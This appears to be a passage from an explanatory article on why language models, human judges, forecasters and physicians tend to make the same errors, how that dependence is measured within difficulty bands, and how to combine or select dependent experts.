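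The format of a question also affects how often all models fail together. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong only about once in three million questions, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model understands. Chen removed the options from 79 of the GPQA questions and had five language models grade the answers. All the tested models got the same 10 questions wrong, although at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, so the questions had also become harder, as expected when the correct answer is no longer shown.

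Errors in numerical answers are also strongly correlated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. The models tended to miss in the same direction, so averaging their estimates would leave much of the error. Using different models still helps more than asking one model again. Across four data sets, errors correlated at 0.37 to 0.60 between single estimates from different models, and at 0.73 to 0.91 between two estimates from the same model.

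*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasts on 568 questions. This correlation is harder to interpret because forecasters share the unpredictable part of their errors, as the two house valuers did. Three models that made the best possible forecasts from the same information would have perfectly correlated errors.

### A vote on Colombian law

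In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 answered only 84.3% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. They conclude that voting doesn't help because the models get the same questions wrong. They add that the correct answer is among the models' answers, but that no unsupervised method of combining them can recover it.

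Another possible explanation is that weak voters outvoted the best model, since the models' accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. The table compares the results with two extreme cases that have the same individual accuracies. In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, each model is right on every question that a weaker model gets right. A majority in these two cases means at least eight correct models.

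| | Independent errors | Observed | Strict ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 models right | 1% | 31.1% | 57.7% |
| Majority right | About 98% | 84.3% | 72.8% |
| At least one model right | Practically 100% | 98.4% | 90.5% |

Shared errors hurt the vote, as Manrique and colleagues say. If errors had been independent, the weak models would have done little harm, and the majority would have easily beaten the best model. But the vote also lost to the best model because the models differed in ability. If all 15 had been equally accurate and had always failed on the same questions, the majority would have been exactly as accurate as each of them. The actual vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the average model, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best.

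Chen found the same effect of weak voters in smaller groups. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on the mixed questions. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, three different models did slightly better than three answers from the best one.

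The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of what the group knows, because 15 models guessing at random would produce at least one correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. All 15 models failed on only five questions, but that is far more than the practically zero expected if their errors were independent.

Manrique and colleagues also looked at why every model missed five of the questions. One question depended on an official resolution that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific answer. At least three of the five failures therefore had more to do with the questions than with the models' knowledge of law.

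When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it isn't comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67% on that measure, and a single failing model would always score 100%.

### Hard questions and tempting wrong options

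If differences in question difficulty were the only source of dependence, pairs of equally accurate models would have roughly equal error correlations. The correlations in these studies differ between pairs, so something about the models must matter too. However, being from the same company adds little. In Chen's data, the average error correlation on the mixed questions was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Most of the dependence therefore comes from something that models from different companies share, which could be the questions or the way the industry trains its models.

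Goel and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They extended Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency so that two models agree only if they favour the same option, and used the probability each model gives to every option. A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They compared only models from different developers, yet among the 130 models, the more accurate ones were still more similar.

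They then sorted the questions by how many models had answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, though slightly higher on the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty doesn't explain the trend. But the check doesn't rule out difficulty, because it averages over models of all levels of ability. That would require showing that similarity still rises with model accuracy among equally difficult questions. The measure also assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options, so tempting wrong options make models look more similar than they are.

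In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a baseline that better accounts for tempting wrong options. They gave 38 models ten sets of questions and asked each question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected from this baseline. On a scale where 0 is the expected level and 1 is the maximum, the average excess ranged from 0.09 for the pairs whose writing was least alike to 0.17 for those whose writing was most alike.

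Tempting options alone therefore don't explain the shared wrong answers. But the baseline also assumes that the two models fail independently, so some of the excess may come from hard questions that both got wrong. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate failing on the same question from choosing the same wrong answer. The link with writing style is more informative, because every pair answered the same test questions, so the questions alone can't explain why pairs with similar writing shared more errors. They measured similarity in writing on separate, open-ended prompts by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' text.

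*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) controls for difficulty more directly, by removing the average deviation on each question before correlating the models. The correlation remained at 0.84 among one group of models but was 0.09 between Claude and Gemini. These figures can't be compared with Chen's because they are based on a score called fidelity deviation, not on whether answers were right or wrong. They do suggest that answering the same question doesn't make every pair of models deviate together.

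In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together for reasons other than overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options and counted a question as correct only if a model got every version right, the remaining pattern was barely significant and came mainly from that same model and two pairs of near-duplicates. A weak pattern would be easy to miss with only 24 models, but the result is a reason not to treat every shared error as shared ignorance.

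### Shared training

Most models learn from similar public text, and many are then trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models with this instruction training. For example, the base versions of a Falcon model and a Llama model had a similarity of 0.04, while the instruction-trained versions had 0.17. They suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data.

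Goel and colleagues also tested a Falcon model that uses a different architecture, Mamba. Its instruction-trained version had a similarity of only 0.07 with the same Llama model, so architecture may matter too. But this comparison involves very few models, and they doubt that changing the architecture is enough to make models' errors diverse.

These measurements do not isolate the effect of training data. Models from one company share engineers and training methods as well as text, and a model that writes like another may have learned from its output. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and measure how often they get the same questions wrong. Until someone does this at scale, shared training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but the size of its effect is unknown.

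### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys inflate the error correlation between accurate models, as the wrong image labels in the previous section do. They can inflate Kim and colleagues' statistic even more, because two models that are both right always give the same answer.

Suppose 5% of the answers in the answer key for a set of four-option questions are wrong, and two models make independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. When both models are wrong, their answers should match 33% of the time. When they are scored against the faulty key, the measured match rate is 37% if each model is really wrong on 40% of questions, 55% if each is wrong on 20%, and 78% if each is wrong on 10%. Errors in the key can therefore produce the pattern that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, in which more accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. Convincing wrong options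 can do the same if most of the questions that accurate models still miss have one.

Wrong answer keys can't explain all of the matching between models' wrong answers, though. Goel and colleagues put the accuracy of a large Llama model at only 51% on ten-option questions from the same leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used. For two models that are each wrong on half of such questions, the rate at which their wrong answers match would rise from 11% to 14% if 5% of the answer keys were wrong. That is far below the 42% that Kim and colleagues measured.

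*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, the study of rough estimates, found possibly wrong answers in its key for 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. On the Colombian test, Manrique and colleagues found one faulty question among the ten hardest, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". One of the 15 models gave the answer in the key for that question.

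Automatic grading can cause similar errors even when the answer key is right. Chen first used a program that looked for the first answer letter in each response, which misjudged models that wrote long answers. Correcting it changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. Chen also found that all 67 models missed 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems, while a statistical model fitted to the error correlation of every pair predicted only 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to problems that defeat all models at once. Wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern, because correct answers would be marked wrong however many good models were added. Checking the 17 problems by hand could settle the question.

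### Models with different evidence

Kim, Goel, Chen, Manrique and their colleagues gave every model each question in full. The models differed in what they had learned, but none received evidence that another lacked. These tests therefore resemble Knight and Leveson's experiment more than the case of two cashiers who check different features of a banknote, and they don't measure how independent the errors would be if each model received different documents.

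Such a test might find less dependence between errors on some of the Colombian questions. Two of the ten hardest required the same missing resolution, and a model that had it might have answered them while the others still failed. The resolution would not have helped with an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Dividing the evidence could also create new joint failures on questions that require both a statute and a court ruling, as it did for the pressure and temperature programs.

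## Studies of human judges and forecasters

Psychologists often describe human judgement with Egon Brunswik's lens model. A judge estimates something they can't observe, such as how ill a patient is, from observable features called cues, such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure. Each cue has some relationship with the true quantity, and the judge gives each cue some weight. The judge's validity is the correlation between their estimates and the true values.

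Researchers typically use the lens model to compare a judge with the truth. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, adapted it to compare judges with each other. They found that the correlation between cues is usually the strongest influence on the correlation between judges. This seems to contradict the LessWrong objector's claim that correlations between features aren't what matters.

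### Five influences on agreement

In Broomell and Budescu's model, each judge's estimate is a weighted average of the cues plus random noise. Every judge has access to every cue, and each judge's weights are never negative and add up to one. The correlation between two judges' estimates depends on five parameters:

- ρc, the average correlation between the cues
- N, the number of cues
- σw², the variance of a judge's weights, which is 0 if the judge weights all cues equally and 1/N if the judge uses only one
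- ρw, the correlation between the two judges' weights
- δ, a measure of unreliability: the variance of a judge's noise divided by the variance of the estimate without noise

If σw² and δ are the same for both judges, their estimates have a correlation of

[ρc + (1 − ρc)P] / ([ρc + (1 − ρc)S] × (1 + δ)),

where P = (N − 1)ρwσw² + 1/N and S = (N − 1)σw² + 1/N.

S is the sum of one judge's squared weights. P is the sum, across cues, of the product of the two judges' weights, so it is zero if they have no cue in common.

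Suppose there are four cues, each pair correlates at 0.5, and δ is 1/9. One judge gives the cues weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them the same weights in reverse order. Then S is 0.30 and P is 0.20, and the correlation between their estimates is 0.60/(0.65 × 1.11), or 0.83. The judges rank the cues in opposite orders of importance, yet their estimates are strongly correlated. The table applies the formula to other cases.

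| How the two judges weight four cues | Correlation of estimates if the cues are uncorrelated | Correlation of estimates if the cues correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same weights in reverse order | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Two cues each, equally weighted, none in common | 0 | 0.60 |

Judges agree more when there are more cues, when the cues are more correlated and when the judges weight them more similarly. Noise and uneven weights reduce agreement. Over most of the range that Broomell and Budescu consider realistic, the correlation between cues affects agreement more than the weights do. They conclude that uncorrelated judges are very rare because, with three or more cues, judges are uncorrelated only if the cues are uncorrelated and the judges use entirely different ones.

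### Sixteen baseball fans

Broomell and Budescu tested the formula on 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts who played in fantasy leagues. The participants estimated the worth of players from four or five statistics, without seeing the players' names. They judged 40 players in each of two sessions. Twenty players appeared in both, which let the researchers measure each judge's consistency. The researchers estimated each judge's weights by regression, then used the formula to predict how well the judges in each group would agree.

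| Statistics shown to the group | Average correlation between cues | Predicted correlation between judges | Observed correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five for batters | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Four of these, less correlated | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Four of these, more correlated | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Five for pitchers | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The predictions are close, but the test is fairly easy because the weights and the noise came from the judgements of the same people whose agreement the formula then predicted. The correlation between cues alone doesn't explain the results, since the second group agreed more than the first even though its cues were less correlated. Each group had only three to five members, so one unusual judge could make a large difference.

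More importantly for the objector's claim, the experiment did not test judges who use different features. In each of the 25 pairs that Broomell and Budescu compared, both judges came from the same group, so they had seen the same statistics.

### Why agreement is not shared error

Broomell and Budescu model the correlation between judgements, but the objector's claim is about errors, so their result doesn't refute it. Their formula gives a correlation of zero between the judgements of two judges who use separate, uncorrelated cues. The two house valuers from earlier use such cues, yet their errors correlate at 0.57. The two garden thermometers are the opposite case, because their readings correlate at 0.80 and their errors are uncorrelated.

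Accurate judges also have to agree with each other, whatever cues they use. Broomell and Budescu build on a formula that Hogarth published in 1978. If J judges each have validity v and their estimates have an average correlation of ρ, the validity of their average is

v√J / √(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

A high correlation between excellent judges may reflect only their accuracy. The validity of the judges' average can't exceed 1, so if J judges each have validity v, their average correlation ρ must be at least (Jv² − 1)/(J − 1). Two judges with a validity of 0.9 must correlate at 0.62 or more, and ten such judges must correlate at 0.79 or more on average.

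Broomell and Budescu considered this explanation and found only weak support for it. The baseball judges had an average validity of 0.66, at which two judges could correlate as low as −0.13, but only if they deviated from the truth in opposite directions. If the judges had nothing in common except the truth, their estimates would correlate at about the square of their validity, or 0.44. The observed correlation averaged 0.75 over the 25 pairs, so accuracy explains only part of the agreement. Among players of equal worth, two judges' estimates would still correlate at between 0.5 and 0.6. This suggests substantial shared error, as one might expect from judges who see the same few statistics.

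The correlation between judgements still helps predict how much another judge will improve an average, which was Broomell and Budescu's question. If five judges each have a validity of 0.66 and their estimates correlate at 0.75, their average has a validity of 0.74. If the estimates correlated at 0.4, the average's validity would be 0.92. But the correlation does not measure how the judgements relate once the true answer is fixed, which someone needs to know to add log odds. Nor does it measure how often two doctors miss the same tumour, which a hospital needs to know if it asks both to read each scan.

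Published figures often do not distinguish correlations between experts' forecasts from correlations between their errors. For example, Broomell and Budescu list correlations "between experts" of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, without separating the two kinds.

### Panels of specialists

Measuring errors requires questions with known answers. Roger Cooke's "classical model" for combining expert opinion includes such questions, called seed questions, so that experts who do well on them can receive more weight. For example, a panel on food-borne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2007) reviews 45 panels that used this method.

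*An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) looked for two kinds of dependence in all the studies in the database. Errors are dependent within an expert if, for example, a volcanologist who overestimates one quantity tends to overestimate others too. They are dependent between experts if two volcanologists tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Wilson found that dependence between experts was more common. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that very few experts in the same data had errors that were strongly correlated across questions.

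In the studies where experts' errors depended on each other, models that included this dependence also produced better forecasts. According to the website Experts in Uncertainty, seed questions are meant to deal with dependence within experts, while methods of combining judgements generally ignore dependence between them. If Wilson is right, dependence within experts is the less common of the two, so the usual methods correct for the rarer problem.

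However, half of the 45 panels had ten seed questions or fewer. With ten questions, the errors of two independent experts have about a 5% chance of showing a correlation stronger than 0.63 in either direction. A panel of ten independent experts has 45 pairs, so about two would exceed that level by chance. A real correlation of 0.3 would usually go undetected. Measuring even one expert's calibration takes many more questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The newer panels that Cooke and colleagues analysed have about 12 questions each.

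Differences between experts matter in these panels, as well as differences between questions. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers within each of the newer panels, so that each "expert" became a mixture of several people but every question stayed as hard as before. If experts differed only by luck, the best expert in a shuffled panel should look about as good as the best in the original. The original panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would explain, so some experts were better than their colleagues.

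Researchers also can't use the seed questions alone to determine whether different features lead to independent errors, because an expert's answer doesn't show which cues the expert used. Two volcanologists may have relied on different measurements or on the same textbook. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) could help, because experts must say what evidence they are using before they give individual estimates, discuss them and agree on a joint one. Williams and colleagues used both methods with one group of experts while planning a clinical trial. By doing the same with many more seed questions, researchers could check whether experts who cite different evidence make less dependent errors.

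### Doctors and language models

Medical cases allow much larger studies of joint errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,762 physicians' responses to 2,133 written cases, about 19 per case. The study also gave the cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models listed five possible diagnoses, and the physicians could give one or several. In the table, a miss means the correct diagnosis was not on the list, and the ranges cover the five models.

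| Who gave the diagnosis | Missed, all cases | Missed, cases that the other side also missed |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 49% | 62–70% of the cases a model missed |
| Five physicians combined | 22% | 35–45% of the cases a model missed |
| One language model | 34–54% | 49–69% of the cases one physician missed |
| One language model | 34–54% | 68–83% of the cases five physicians missed |

Physicians and models missed the same cases more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The most accurate model and a randomly chosen physician missed about 24% of cases in common, compared with an expected 17%. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.3, and the correlation was similar for the least accurate model.

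Zöller and colleagues emphasise that physicians and models make complementary errors. Adding one physician improved every model's performance, and when a model missed the correct diagnosis, a single physician found it 30% to 38% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the physician would have found it 51% of the time.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring joint errors by difficulty. A case that five physicians together get wrong is probably harder than one that a single physician gets wrong, and the models missed more of these cases too. The same things therefore seem to make a case hard for physicians and for models. A more direct test would sort the cases by the share of physicians who failed and check whether a physician's errors and a model's errors are independent among cases of similar difficulty. With about 19 responses per case, these data could support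 a rough version of that test. Any remaining dependence would need another explanation, such as physicians and models having learned the same mistaken rule from the medical literature.

Some of the joint misses may also be artefacts. Zöller and colleagues used software to translate free-text diagnoses into standard medical terms, and a wrongly translated official answer would have the same effect as a wrong answer key. However, the platform's editors picked cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded both very hard cases and very common, straightforward ones. Difficulty probably varies more in a real clinic, which would make errors there more dependent. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

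When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same first diagnosis less often than two models did. So when Zöller and colleagues combined the lists of diagnoses, wrong diagnoses tended to scatter while correct ones accumulated. This advantage disappears on yes/no questions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

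## Measuring error dependence and combining experts accordingly

Measuring how much two experts' errors depend on each other requires inputs that neither expert has trained on and whose true answers are reliably known. For example, a doctor and a program could each decide which of 1,000 such chest X-rays show pneumonia.

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 820 | 80 | 900 |
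| Doctor wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10% × 12%, or 1.2%, of the X-rays. The actual joint failure rate is 4%. For two experts with error rates q₁ and q₂ and joint failure rate J, the error correlation is

(J − q₁q₂) / √(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)),

which is 0.028/0.0975, or 0.29. Anyone who plans to multiply the experts' odds should make separate tables for patients with and without pneumonia, because that rule requires independence within each class.

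The next step is to repeat the calculation among inputs of similar difficulty. Here 200 of the X-rays are blurred.

| X-rays | Doctor wrong | Program wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 120 | 40 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 800 sharp | 24 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 200 blurred | 76 | 88 | 39 | 33 | 0.12 |

If the experts' errors were independent within each band, there would be about 34 joint failures, so blur explains 22 of the 28 beyond the expected 12. The remaining correlation of 0.12 could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200.

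The difficulty bands can be based on a visible property such as blur, or on the share of other experts who failed on the same input. They can't be based on the two experts' own errors, because that would distort the correlation. For example, among X-rays that exactly one of the two misread, their errors correlate at −1 by construction. Narrower bands mix easier and harder inputs less, but each contains fewer inputs.

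It also matters whether the bands measure difficulty for people or for models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer to each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli then grouped the items into bands by how much the people had disagreed and shuffled each model's errors within each band, which left a correlation of 0.06. Human disagreement therefore explains little of the dependence between the models' errors. Difficulty could still be the cause, because items that people agree on may be hard for models, as some line drawings were in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment.

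With more than two experts, it helps to count how many fail on each input, because pairwise figures don't show whether an input is hard or misleading. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

### How many inputs the measurement takes

Estimating the dependence between experts' errors takes far more items when errors are rare than when they are common. Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the items, and the estimate of their dependence settled after about 200 items.

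Two experts that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n inputs is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about three million. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher than one in a million therefore takes about three million labelled inputs without a joint failure. Even two experts whose failures were independent would probably not pass this test, because they would be expected to fail together about three times in three million inputs.

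Ruling out strong dependence takes much less data. If the error correlation were 0.1, the two experts would fail together about once in 10,000 inputs, and 30,000 inputs without a joint failure would rule out that rate at the same confidence level. The tester could then claim that the pair is about ten times as reliable as one expert, but not that it is a thousand times as reliable.

### The effective number of experts

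Suppose n experts' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. By the formula that Tumer and Ghosh applied to classifiers, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten experts with an error correlation of 0.26 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.26), or about three independent experts. A hundred count as 3.7, and adding more can never raise the count above 1/0.26, or about 3.8. Kohli's nine models count as 2.2, and the first five alone count as 1.96.

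*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes/no votes, using the variance of the share of experts who are right. But a majority vote is correct only when that share is above one half, and the variance alone doesn't determine how often that happens. In both the hard and the misleading populations of inputs described earlier, 101 experts are equivalent to 3.9 independent ones by this formula, yet the majority is wrong in 1.1% of votes in the hard population and 19.6% in the misleading one.

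*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that with more than two possible answers, the accuracy of a large vote approaches the share of inputs on which the correct answer is the most common one. Extra voters can therefore keep improving accuracy long after the effective number of voters has stopped growing, provided the wrong votes are spread across different answers.

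The effective number of experts also applies only to averaging. The two house valuers, whose errors correlate at 0.57, count as 1.27 experts. That figure correctly predicts the gain from averaging their predictions but underestimates the gain from adding their predicted departures from the average price.

### Shrinking the summed log odds

One way to combine dependent experts is to add their changes in log odds from the starting value and shrink the sum. Suppose these changes are normally distributed within each class with the same spread, and every pair has a within-class correlation of ρ. For n experts, Bayes' rule then gives a combined change equal to the sum divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. If ten experts each move from 50% to 75% and ρ is 0.26, the combined odds are about 27:1, or 96%. Treating the experts as independent would give 99.998%, and treating them as copies would give 75%.

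This correction fails when the dependence has a different form. The thickness and density readings of worn banknotes have a within-class correlation of zero, so the formula would not shrink the sum. If two cashiers agree and each always reports their overall accuracy, 90.15%, the formula would give combined odds of 84:1 instead of the correct 26:1. Using the correlation between their errors, 0.26, gives 34:1, which is closer but still too high.

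The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much evidence the experts share. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, model experts who each see a private sample and may also see a common one. Suppose two analysts initially consider every default rate equally likely, and each examines two loans that both defaulted. Each then gives the next loan a 75% chance of default. If they examined four different loans, the combined probability should be 5/6, or 83%. If they shared one loan, it should be 80%, and if they shared both, 75%. Multiplying their odds would give 90%, which is too high even when they share no loans, because every loan is evidence about the same unknown default rate.

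Lichtendahl and colleagues also point out that "extreme" should mean far from the starting probability, not far from 50%. In a city where it rains on 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. Averaging forecasts counts the 10% once for each forecaster instead of once in total, so pushing the average away from 10% often improves it. When forecasters share evidence, the average needs a smaller push, and it can even be better to pull it back towards 10%.

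A forecaster without past data can't estimate ρ. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively recommends, in that case, averaging the log odds and multiplying by a fixed factor, about 1.73 for large groups. A unanimous forecast of 75% from a large group would then become 87%. This is a reasonable default, but it gives the same answer whether the group consists of copies of one forecaster or of people with separate evidence.

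### Learning the combination from data

With enough labelled inputs, a combiner can learn how much weight to give each expert. One simple method is logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of the experts' log odds that best predicts the labels. An expert that mostly repeats another receives little extra weight. The labelled inputs must not come from the experts' training data, or the combiner will favour whichever expert memorised that data best.

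The amount of data limits how complicated a combiner can be. Ten experts have 45 pairwise correlations, and their yes/no verdicts can form 1,024 patterns. According to *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, errors in estimating skill and correlation can make the combined forecast worse than a simple average. The paper instead uses one common correlation for every pair, and reports better results than other methods on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with little history. Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu found that a maximum-likelihood combination was preferable when there was good information about the correlations, though they tested this on synthetic data.

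Another option is to model difficulty directly. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, treat each forecast as the product of a forecaster's skill and a question's difficulty. In this model, reports are correlated because forecasters answer the same questions. This is close to Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why programs fail together. The model can't fully protect against misleading questions, because a new question on which everyone is confidently wrong looks just like an easy one.

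Kohli tested several combiners on the nine judges and concluded that the judges' correlated errors, not the method of combining votes, limit the panel's accuracy. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, while independent judges would have reached about 94%. Weights based on the correlations between errors helped on one data set and did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

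The conclusion about combining is too strong. The judges were right on 64% to 72% of the items, so weighting them by accuracy is almost the same as an equal vote. On another collection of sentence pairs, the majority vote and the accuracy-weighted vote were both right on 77.7% of items, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right on 84.2%. Giving that model all the weight would have closed 46% of the gap between the majority vote and the 91.7% predicted for independent judges. Anyone with enough labels to estimate each judge's accuracy could have found this improvement.

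### Choosing which experts to ask

Each extra expert takes time or money, so the choice of members can matter more than the combining rule. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that if experts on a balanced yes/no task make independent errors and all beat chance, the best group of k experts is the k most accurate. This no longer holds when errors are dependent, because an accurate expert may add nothing to a group that already contains its near-copy.

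They measure what an expert adds in bits of information about the true answer. If the pattern of errors is the same for both true answers, the gain from adding an expert is

information in its own answers − overlap with the group's answers + dependence between its errors and the group's errors.

The three-coin example shows why the last term is added. Each person sees one coin and is right about the majority 75% of the time, which provides 0.19 bits. The second person's answers share no information with the first's, but their errors are dependent because the two are never wrong together, and this contributes another 0.12 bits. The second person therefore adds 0.31 bits, more than the first did. Dependence between errors is useful if the person combining the answers knows what form it takes.

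Turkmen and colleagues turned this into a selection method that repeatedly adds the model with the largest gain. They tested it on medical and general-knowledge questions converted to true-or-false form. With five models, its error rate on the medical questions was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. With six models, its error rate on the general-knowledge questions was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate.

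The method also beat a common rule that rewards accuracy and penalises overlap but ignores the dependence between errors. On the medical questions, that rule chose GPT-4.1-nano as its third model, with an accuracy of only 67%, while the new method chose Qwen3-235B, with an accuracy of 77%. Selecting for diversity without considering how errors depend on each other can add weak models to a group.

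The gains over a single model were small. In one of the medical runs, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of questions, and using five models improved accuracy by less than a percentage point. Performance also got worse in large groups, with the error rate on the general questions rising to 17.1% when all 13 models were used. Turkmen and colleagues' combiner looks up the most likely truth for each pattern of answers, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, more than the 8,000 questions available to learn them from.

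Even an ideal combiner would reach a limit. Turkmen and colleagues assume that each model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and that the scores of any two models correlate at ρ. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and ρ is 0.55, about the average they found on the medical questions, the error rate can't fall below 13% however many models vote. In this model, 13% is also the share of misleading inputs, on which most models fail. (The ρ of 0.55 describes the hidden scores and corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.33, so it doesn't belong in the formula for the effective number.)

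If we know which experts are related, we can let each family vote first and then take a vote among the families. According to *Hidden Clones* (2026), this helps when errors are more correlated within families than between them, when no family is usually wrong, and when one large family would otherwise dominate. It would have done little for Kohli's panel, where the average error correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies.

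Asking one model to vary its approach is a poor substitute for finding a different expert. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to make a model's answers to competition mathematics problems less dependent on one another by assigning a different reasoning strategy to each try.

### Recognising hard inputs

As the worn banknotes showed, adding log odds can be right despite correlated errors if every expert recognises a hard input and lowers its confidence accordingly. It also matters whether hard inputs are equally common for both true answers. If both cashiers can see how worn a note is, the joint likelihood ratio of what they observe is

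(how much more common this wear is on genuine notes than on forged ones) × L₁ × L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two readings on a note with that wear. Multiplying the cashiers' odds is exact only if the first factor is 1, meaning that this wear is equally common on genuine and forged notes.

But wear may itself be evidence. Suppose 25% of genuine notes are worn and only 5% of forged ones, and half of all notes are forged. Wear then favours "genuine" by 5:1, while a reading from a worn note favours the answer it gives by only about 1.5:1. If both cashiers' readings point to "forged", each cashier should still report a 77% chance that the note is genuine. Multiplying the odds from their reports counts the wear twice and gives 92%, whereas counting it once gives 69%.

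Experts who are well calibrated overall may not meet this condition. The cashiers who always report 90% are right 90% of the time, but they are overconfident on worn notes and underconfident on crisp ones. Comparing confidence with accuracy within each band of difficulty would reveal this.

If experts can't adjust their confidence, someone can set the hard inputs aside for a more careful examination. Setting aside the 20% of notes that are worn leaves very few undetected errors, because when the cashiers agree about a crisp note, they are wrong only about once in 1,800 notes. Setting aside only the 13% of notes on which the cashiers disagree leaves errors on 3.8% of the rest.

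Disagreement among experts is a popular warning sign because it requires no separate measure of difficulty, but it misses inputs that all the experts get wrong in the same way. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Disagreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the items where at least one model disagreed.

### Tests without known answers

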